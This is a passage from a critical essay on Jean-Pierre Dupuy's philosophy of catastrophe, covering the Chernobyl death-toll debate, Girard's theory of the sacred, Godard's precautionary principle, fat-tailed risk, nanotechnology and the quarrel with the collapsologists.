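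This is a good reason to distrust any single number. Even the wide range that Cardis and colleagues give does not fully allow for the possibility that the line bends or stops at very low doses. But this uncertainty doesn't justify presenting 4,000 as the total, because leaving out millions of people has the same effect as assuming that none of them will die from the radiation.

Scientists have not settled the matter since. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the linear model. Gale wrote in August 2026 that most scientists accept the model, but he called the projections "fundamentally unverifiable". He says the Forum predicted 10,000 deaths, so forty years after the accident specialists still disagree about what the official figure was.

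### Deaths without names

Dupuy says that the experts made a "forest of corpses" vanish by treating the deaths of people nobody can name as deaths that did not happen. He finds their mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the British philosopher Derek Parfit lists five errors in "moral mathematics". Two of these are ignoring very small chances of a large effect, and ignoring effects too small to notice even when they affect a great many people. In Parfit's best-known example, each of a thousand torturers increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount that no victim can feel, but together the torturers inflict agony.

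Dupuy connects this with the ancient paradox of the heap, in which adding one hair never stops a bald man from being bald, but adding enough hairs does. He gives voting as a modern example. Unless an election is tied, each voter can truthfully say that her ballot changed nothing, although the ballots together decide the result. People avoid this problem by attributing the choice to a collective, as when commentators said that the French people, in their wisdom, had narrowly approved the Maastricht treaty. Dupuy argues that if we can talk this way, we can also say that Chernobyl killed tens of thousands.

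The comparison with voting makes Dupuy's case look weaker than it is. He admits that the collective voter is a fiction, and death, unlike baldness, has a sharp boundary. If the linear model is right, 5,000 particular people in the example die earlier than they otherwise would have, though we don't know who they are. They are more like lottery winners, because the organisers of a lottery can predict how many people will win without knowing who they will be. Parfit's point about small chances then applies directly.

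But it cannot show that the small chances are real, which is a question for biology. In *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness*, Dupuy concludes that counting these deaths and leaving them out are both ethical choices. Whether to publish an uncertain toll is an ethical choice, but the number of people who die does not depend on ethics.

Dupuy assumed in the book that the nuclear officials were competent and honest, and says that anti-nuclear activists sent him death threats for it. He thought the situation was worse if they were, since wicked officials could easily be replaced. But in the 2007 text he also accuses the nuclear lobby of "the most scandalous dissimulations", and explains that it fears public panic more than its own machines. People can deceive without malice, but officials who hide a danger to prevent panic are still responsible in the ordinary sense, and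 we can judge them without a new theory of evil.

Dupuy's views on fossil fuel gave him another reason to care about nuclear power. In 2003 he had warned that fossil fuel was running out, but by 2006 he was arguing that there was far too much of it, because humanity could safely burn only a third of known reserves. Henri Prévot, a French civil servant, had a plan to cut France's emissions to a third with the help of nuclear power. Dupuy doubted that this was compatible with an open society if nuclear safety depended on secrecy. By Illich's test, though, he would also have to compare nuclear power with the alternatives. Even 40,000 deaths over eighty years average 500 a year, while Gale puts deaths from coal mining at 10,000 a year, although coal also supplies more energy.

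### Fate in place of the sacred

In *La marque du sacré*, Dupuy asks what used to limit human action. The opening chapter, which appeared in English in *The Mark of the Sacred* (2013), starts from Illich's view that, besides nature and human violence, humanity is threatened by its own power to start things it cannot stop. Dupuy thinks religion, tragic drama and politics arose from the experience of this power and set limits on what people could do. Modern technology extends the power into nature itself, at a time when people no longer believe in the old limits.

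Dupuy follows René Girard on the origin of those limits. Girard held that people want things because others want them, which makes them rivals. Rivalry spreads by imitation until everyone is fighting everyone, and then the crowd turns on one arbitrary victim. The killing brings sudden peace, so people credit the victim with both causing and ending the crisis, and make the victim a god. Rituals repeat the killing in a controlled form, prohibitions keep rivals apart, and myths tell the story from the killers' side. In the interview *Borrowed robe of sacred*, from the Czech magazine *A2*, Dupuy says that the sacred "contains" violence in both senses of the word, because it holds violence back and is itself violent.

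This is Dupuy's model of self-transcendence, in which people produce something that then seems to stand above them. According to Girard, Christianity broke the mechanism because the Gospels present the victim as innocent. Once people know this, killing a scapegoat no longer brings peace.

Dupuy calls current attempts to return to the sacred barbaric, and he worries about what the writer André Gorz called eco-fascism, a moral order that rulers impose in the name of survival. He thinks a free society has to limit itself, but he also rejects Rousseau's view that humans are responsible for everything, because it leaves nothing above them. The fixed future of his earlier papers could take the place of the gods, since people make the future but can still experience it as outside their control. In *Pensar lo más cerca del apocalipsis*, he asks readers to imagine themselves after the catastrophe,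 look back, and see it as a fate that they could have chosen to avoid.

Dupuy calls this fate a vital fiction and compares it to a novel. Readers know that the author could have ended the story differently, but they follow it as if the ending were inevitable. This account is hard to reconcile with his objection to calling projected time a psychological device.

Girard's theory makes the difficulty worse, because it holds that scapegoating brought peace only as long as the crowd did not understand what it was doing. If understanding scapegoating stopped it from working, then knowing that a fate is invented should weaken its effect too. Novels do move people who know they are fiction, but readers can stop at any time and don't have to give up a car or a holiday.

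Dupuy also knows how extravagant Girard's theory sounds. He writes that only a madman who ignored every norm of the human sciences could claim that history has one meaning and that Christianity alone reveals it, and then names Girard as the madman. Dupuy's own proposal requires only that people once obeyed limits they believed came from outside, which is much easier to accept than Girard's claim that a founding murder lies behind every culture.

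### Fukushima and the markets

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The survivors of Hiroshima had described the bomb as a tsunami, and now a real tsunami had caused a nuclear disaster in the same country. In his Tokyo lecture that June, Dupuy said the differences between natural, industrial and moral catastrophe were disappearing, and compared this to the confusion of signs in the Book of Revelation. He later added a postscript on Japan to the American edition of *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis*.

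The symbolism does little to explain the accident. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but it put off acting. This delay better illustrates Dupuy's older claim that people do not believe what they know. He also thought Fukushima might end the West's hopes for nuclear energy. Gale counts more than 400 reactors in operation in 2026 and more than 50 under construction, and describes the cancers forecast from Fukushima as "few, if any".

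In *L'Avenir de l'économie* (2012), Dupuy applies self-transcendence to markets. *Dupuy se siening van ekonomisme*, a review essay in the South African journal *Koers*, summarises the argument. Buyers and firms take prices as given, although together they set them. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century thinkers hoped that commerce would calm the passions that religion could no longer restrain, so Dupuy sees the economy as the successor to the sacred. After the crash of 2008, journalists called the crisis a tsunami, and governments sacrificed jobs and public services to calm the markets, as people had once sacrificed to gods. He calls this submission "economystification".

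The parallel works well for prices, which each person faces as an outside fact, but less well for governments, which have more power than any single buyer. The *Koers* essay mentions the London conference of 1953 on West Germany's debts, where governments took effective action on a huge financial problem.

Dupuy takes his model for a better attitude to the future from Max Weber's account of the Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided who would be saved but worked hard anyway and took success as a sign that they were among the chosen. Dupuy compares them to the player in Newcomb's problem who takes only the closed box. But the Calvinists were hoping for a good future, which makes them more like the French planners than like people who expect a disaster and must prevent it.

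The 2012 book also returns to anonymous deaths, with a story in which an inventor offers a president a device that will bring back prosperity but kill 20,000 people a year. The horrified president refuses the device, which is the car. Dupuy takes this to show how easily people accept deaths once they can regard them as traffic statistics. But the president has heard only a vague promise of growth, while drivers know what a car does for them, so part of the difference may come from the benefits each expects in return for the deaths.

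## How economists and philosophers of risk responded

Dupuy's main opponent among economists was Olivier Godard of the CNRS, France's national research agency, who worked at the École polytechnique, where Dupuy taught. Godard defended the precautionary principle, which France wrote into its constitution in 2005. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, Godard (2006) presented the principle chiefly as a demand for early action, balanced by the requirement that measures be provisional and proportionate. He argued that there were good reasons to keep the principle separate from catastrophism, and that the versions of catastrophism he examined, including those of Jonas and Dupuy, were internally inconsistent.

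### A rule that forbids everything

Godard had argued against Jonas in a March 2002 talk, published in Godard and Lagadec's *Crises et précaution* (2003). Jonas held that people must do nothing that could endanger humanity's survival or its essence, no matter how unlikely the disaster or how great the benefits. He applied this rule only to actions that could end in an apocalypse, so following it requires knowing which actions those are.

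Godard considers four possibilities. If no human action could lead to an apocalypse, the rule never applies. If every action could, as a butterfly's wingbeat can set off a cyclone, the rule forbids everything and gives no help in choosing. It is useful only if a few actions are dangerous, or many but not all. But Jonas also insists that science can never foresee all the distant effects of technology. Nobody can then be certain that any action is safe, so people have to treat every action as dangerous, and the rule again forbids everything.

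This argument works well against a demand for certainty, but less well against a rule based on degrees of plausibility. Nobody can prove that planting a garden won't end civilisation, but there are far better reasons to worry about building ten thousand nuclear warheads. A government could give priority to catastrophes above some threshold of plausibility, and Godard has no obvious reason to object, since he grades suspicions by plausibility himself.

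Dupuy never told people to abstain from everything that might be dangerous, so the argument doesn't refute him directly. But his method has a similar difficulty, because people have to decide which catastrophe to treat as part of the future. If a bare possibility were enough, they would have to include thousands of disasters, some of which would result from preventing others. If they choose by the evidence, they need something like Godard's scale of plausibility before they can begin enlightened doomsaying.

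### Why early suspicions look so grave

Dupuy had objected that nobody can say what is proportionate to unknown damage. Godard answers that authorities should weigh how grave the damage looks so far, how much safety they are aiming for, what the measures cost (including the benefits people would give up), and how much scientific support the suspicion has. A weak suspicion may justify only monitoring or research. As the support grows, authorities can move on to public information, prior authorisation, taxes and restrictions, a temporary suspension and finally a ban. Godard admits that the precautionary principle has nothing to offer where scientists suspect no damage.

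Some people want the strictest measures where the least is known. Godard cites a 1998 report in which the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, defined precaution as requiring proof that there was no risk. He traces this attitude to the mistake of considering only possible harms. Officials who do this can never find anything better than zero harm, so each open hypothesis can only make the risk look worse. The earlier they look, the more hypotheses are open and the graver the risk appears.

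Suppose a new pesticide might kill nobody, 10 people or 1,000 people. Officials who plan for the worst hypothesis that research hasn't ruled out will assume it kills 1,000. If research then rules out that figure, they will assume it kills 10, and the pesticide will seem a hundred times less dangerous. Every other untested product looks just as bad at the same stage, so the worst case is useless for dividing up a budget. If the chance of 1,000 deaths is one in a thousand, that hypothesis adds one expected death, which officials can compare with the pesticide's benefits.

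Godard (2026), looking back on the French debate in *On the Precautionary Principle*, still counted this point among three contributions economists had made to it. The other two support Dupuy's concerns more than his account of economics. Henry and Henry (2002) formally distinguished known risks from ambiguous ones and showed that ignoring the ambiguous ones leads to worse decisions. That weakens Dupuy's complaint that economists since Savage had no use for the distinction. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed that some very prudent people would hold back more resources now if they expected science to reduce their uncertainty later. In his 2002 talk, Godard called this a special case because most precautions cost money now and save none. His exception was greenhouse gases, Dupuy's usual example, because people who consume less today also emit less.

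Godard gives a better account than Dupuy of how to formulate a rule of prudence. But he doesn't explain why governments fail to follow such a rule when the danger is grave and the evidence strong, which was Dupuy's original question about global warming.

### Lakes in the fog

In January 2010 Dupuy returned to the subject in an issue of the French engineering journal *Annales des Mines* to which Godard also contributed. He opened with the question *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?* (2010), "should one criticise the precautionary principle?", and replied that one doesn't shoot at an ambulance. He thought the principle's promoters had gone wrong from the start by basing a new kind of prudence on what people know about a risk. For Dupuy, the need for new prudence comes from the size of the stakes, because people can now destroy on a scale they cannot imagine.

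He supports this with fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but still common enough to dominate the total, whereas on a bell curve they are so rare that they hardly matter. Dupuy lists floods, Caribbean hurricanes, tsunamis and financial bubbles as examples. He credits the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto with explaining how such distributions arise. If 10,000 tokens fall at random into 100 cups, most cups will end up with about 100. But if cups attract more tokens the fuller they are, much as wealth attracts wealth, a few cups will collect enormous numbers.

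In Pareto's distribution, the chance that a quantity exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible value and a lower α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the average of all values above *x* is α/(α − 1) times *x*, for any *x* from *m* up. If this ratio is 1.3 for incomes, people who earn more than the minimum wage earn 1.3 times the minimum wage on average, and people who earn more than a star trader earn on average 1.3 times what he does.

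The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot had illustrated this property with a fable published in the same journal in 1975. A region under permanent fog contains ponds, lakes and oceans whose sizes follow a fat-tailed distribution. A sailor crossing one of them can see the far shore only when he is within a day's sail of it. The longer he has sailed without seeing it, the larger the water probably is, and the farther away he should expect the shore to be. If α is 2, a sailor who has covered ten days' distance should expect ten more. His estimate of the remaining distance is therefore highest just before the shore appears.

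Dupuy thinks speculators are in the same position, because they are most confident just before a bubble bursts. He conjectures that the fraudster Bernard Madoff felt this way as new clients kept arriving. He concludes that the better people's objective reasons for optimism are, the more they should be on their guard, because the end is probably near.

The fable implies the opposite, that the farther the sailor has gone, the less likely he is to arrive soon. With α at 2, a sailor who has covered ten days' distance has a 17% chance of reaching the shore within one more day's sail (1 − (10/11)²). After a hundred days' distance, the chance is 2%. Dupuy replies that optimism is rational on one level and doomsaying on a higher one, where people imagine the journey finished and look back. From there, confidence did peak just before the end. But the sailor was also rightly confident on many earlier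 days, and in the fog he can't tell the last day from the others.

He might still have reason to be more careful if a later arrival did more damage. If the loss on reaching the shore equals the number of days sailed, the expected loss over the next day is about 1.7 after ten days (17% of 10) and about 2 after a hundred (2% of 100), so he should be about as careful as before. If the loss equals the square of the number of days, the expected loss rises from about 17 to about 197, and Dupuy's rule holds. The rule therefore holds when the damage grows faster than the chance of arrival falls, which a fat tail alone does not guarantee.

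The rule also holds when a limit comes closer with time. Dupuy himself mentions the case of human mortality. Where many infants die, a child who survives the first months can expect more remaining years than a newborn, but in old age each further year brings death nearer. Madoff's fraud was more like old age than like a lake in the fog, because it needed ever more clients and was bound to run out of them. An ecosystem approaching a threshold is similar, and in both cases the alarm comes from knowing how the system works.

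Dupuy weighs an extreme event by multiplying its size by its probability, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That method fails if the tail is fat enough, because the average loss is infinite when α is 1 or below. In 2009 the American economist Martin Weitzman argued that something similar happens with climate change. Under standard assumptions, a society should give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of extreme warming unless the economist limits the possible loss, and then the answer may depend heavily on that limit. Weitzman's argument is better support than the lakes for Dupuy's view that huge stakes call for a different kind of prudence. But Weitzman's tail is fat because scientists don't know how strongly the climate will respond, so his argument depends on ignorance as well as high stakes.

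### A procedure for nanotechnology

Critics often complain that enlightened doomsaying doesn't tell anyone what to do or how much to spend. Dupuy came closest to answering them in his work on nanotechnology.

Dupuy first had to explain why ordinary risk assessment was inadequate. In *Les rêves de la raison*, Dupuy (2004) says that a risk requires a possible harm, some degree of likelihood, and a group of people whose loss of welfare measures the harm. The US National Science Foundation had predicted that nanotechnology would change civilisation, but nobody can say whether such a change is good or bad, how likely it is, or how to add up its effects on everyone's welfare. Yet Dupuy complains that trade law allows a country to resist a new technology only by pointing to scientifically established risks, usually to health or the environment. As a result, people whose real worry is that a few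 firms will control the means of reproducing life end up arguing about toxicity.

This is a fair criticism of public debate, but it gives little support to doomsaying, because a change that nobody can call good or bad is not yet a catastrophe. The one obvious catastrophe in the nanotechnology debate was a swarm of self-replicating machines that would consume the biosphere's carbon. Dupuy observes that anyone who denies such machines are possible can easily dismiss this scenario.

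Dupuy and Grinbaum proposed "ongoing normative assessment" the following year. They expected future engineers to set off complex processes on purpose and to count themselves successful when the results surprised them. Forecasters who treat society as a physical system ignore the effect of their own forecasts. Scenario planners consider human decisions but treat them as external, although those decisions depend partly on the scenarios people have heard. Dupuy and Grinbaum also cited Thomas Breuer's theorem that an observer inside a system can never have complete information about its state. The theorem rules out perfect prediction, but predictions can still be useful.

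The procedure begins with research and public debate, through which people form an image of the future. The image should be attractive enough for them to want that future and credible enough to make them work towards it. They also form an image of a catastrophe, repulsive and credible enough to make them prevent it. The catastrophe keeps its small weight, ε. People have to keep revising both images because each one, once published, changes what they do. They also have to revise the standards by which they judge the results, because new technology raises questions that the old standards do not cover. A warning is hard to believe if it comes very early and useless if it comes very late.

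Dupuy and Grinbaum expect people to freeze when they face something unprecedented, and they base this partly on an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds ten red and ten black balls, and another holds twenty balls in unknown proportions. A player chooses an urn and then a colour to bet on. Many people prefer the first urn, although by Savage's theory the second is at least as good, because a player who suspects that one colour is more common can bet on it. This shows that people dislike unknown odds, but Ellsberg's subjects did choose, so it is weak evidence of paralysis.

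Their example of the method in use is Sir John Stevens, then head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't. On 7 July 2005, a few months after their article appeared, bombers killed 52 people in London. One attack cannot refute the method, since the police had prevented others, but it shows that calling an attack inevitable offers little comfort when ε is not very small.

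The procedure resembles Godard's provisional measures, which authorities also revise as they learn, but it gives no guide to how large a response should be. Dupuy and Grinbaum insist that the weight of the catastrophe is not its objective probability, so nobody can multiply that weight by the expected damage to decide between a programme costing ten million euros and one costing a billion. A government could use their images of the future to rouse the public and Godard's four criteria to set the budget. That would be a sensible division of labour, but spending would again depend on the cost-benefit analysis Dupuy criticised.

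### The quarrel with the collapsologists

Dupuy's ideas reached a wider French public through collapsology, the movement that Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens launched with a book in 2015. Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, went further and gave dates. He wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalised society was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, but it had not happened by the end of 2026.

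Dupuy thought the cause was just but the reasoning was badly flawed. In his 2020 article he objected to Cochet's statement that people could now change the fatal path only marginally. He argued that a public that believes this has no reason to act. He quoted the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Dupuy wanted prophets to announce a future that included both the catastrophe and its absence.

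Dupuy also accused the collapsologists of confusing certainty with necessity, and of crediting him with the "absurd" claim that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they consider it certain. Certainty concerns what somebody knows, while necessity concerns whether things could have gone otherwise. The distinction is sound, but his readers had some excuse for the confusion. In 2005 he and Grinbaum had called the catastrophe "altogether inevitable" and said in the same sentence that it would not occur if people applied their method correctly.

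Servigne and Stevens were less fatalistic than Cochet. In a passage quoted in Gillouard's *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* (2020), they say that collapse is certain and for that reason not tragic, because admitting it makes it possible to avoid catastrophic consequences. Anders's parable of Noah arguably fits their position better than Dupuy's, because the ark does not stop the flood.

Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, conclude that the quarrel rests largely on misunderstandings on both sides. They suggest an alternative based on the distinction between events and situations drawn by Gaston Berger, the French philosopher who founded the school of foresight known as *la prospective*. The choice is pointed, since Dupuy and Grinbaum had criticised that school for treating the future as a set of open possibilities. The distinction also suits a collapse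 that takes decades, which has no single date to fear and which people can make better or worse at every stage.

Gillouard, a theologian at Geneva, asks which kind of catastrophism moves people to act. He compares thinkers by whether they place the catastrophe in the future or the present and whether they think it can be avoided. He concludes that catastrophism works best for people who already accept a duty to act and who see the catastrophe as inevitable and under way but its final outcome as uncertain. One of his examples is the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that modern society would break down and kept working against oppression until she died.

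One exceptional life is weak evidence of how most people respond. Gillouard's qualification about duty is more damaging to Dupuy. He finds that even in Jonas, people have to accept an obligation to future generations before they can make themselves afraid for those generations. If so, a frightening image of the future may strengthen the commitment of people who already care but have little effect on everyone else. Dupuy had hoped it would make people who did not yet act believe what they already knew.

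### Near misses and the Doomsday Clock

In the 2020 article, Dupuy offers near misses as a model for a catastrophe that is both present and absent. His daughter took the Air France flight from Rio to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared at sea, and he was still shaken years later. He doubts he would have felt the same if she had flown a month earlier, though her danger would presumably have been much the same. We can therefore learn about fear from the example, but hardly anything about risk.

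Dupuy applies the idea to the Cold War, when the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. McNamara took these episodes as proof of luck, but Dupuy argues that they also protected people by keeping them from complacency. Ten years earlier, in *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?*, he had mocked the claim that deterrence kept the peace, comparing it to the reasoning of a man who throws anti-elephant powder from a train and points to the absence of elephants. The same objection applies to his own claim about near misses. If each of thirty near misses had a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one would do so was 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰), which is a large risk to take to stay alert.

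The Doomsday Clock is a public version of this idea. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, has published it since 1947, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. The hands can move back, as they did to seventeen minutes to midnight in 1991, but midnight stays on the dial, as catastrophe remains in the future Dupuy describes. However, the experts who set the clock judge how dangerous the world is and do not look for a fixed point.

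Dupuy also admits that a lone prophet succeeds more easily when listeners don't know that his prediction takes their reactions into account. He prefers a democratic version, in which a group knowingly adopts a fixed future as a convention. That is plausible for an economic plan, because a steelmaker who expects others to follow the plan profits by following it too, but nobody gains in the same way by agreeing to fear a catastrophe.

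### Readers in France and abroad

French readers took Dupuy seriously from the start, including some he had reason to expect would resist. Futuribles, a foresight journal named after a word for many possible futures, called his 2002 book essential reading. In *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, the philosopher Catherine Larrère put his dispute with the defenders of precaution in context. She found two ideas in Jonas, that people should gain control over their own technical power and plan for the worst case, and argued that later writers had taken them up separately. Some used the first to argue for giving citizens a say in technological choices, while Dupuy took up the second. In 2020 she and Raphaël Larrère published a book against catastrophism called *Le pire n'est pas certain*, "the worst is not certain".

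There has been less response in English, and it has come mostly from outside the philosophy of risk. Shores approached Dupuy through Deleuze, and Hellman, who corrected his treatment of nuclear risk, is an engineer. The translation of the 2002 book, which Childs reviewed, arrived twenty years after the original. By then English-speaking economists and philosophers had their own literature on extreme risks, and Weitzman had reached the problem of fat tails without needing projected time. Godard's side was available in English much earlier, in *The Precautionary Principle and Catastrophism on Tenterhooks* (Godard, 2006), a chapter on the lessons of France's constitutional reform. Dupuy has engaged much more with English-speaking philosophers than they have with him, since he built a good part of his case on Lewis, Parfit, Williams and Anscombe.
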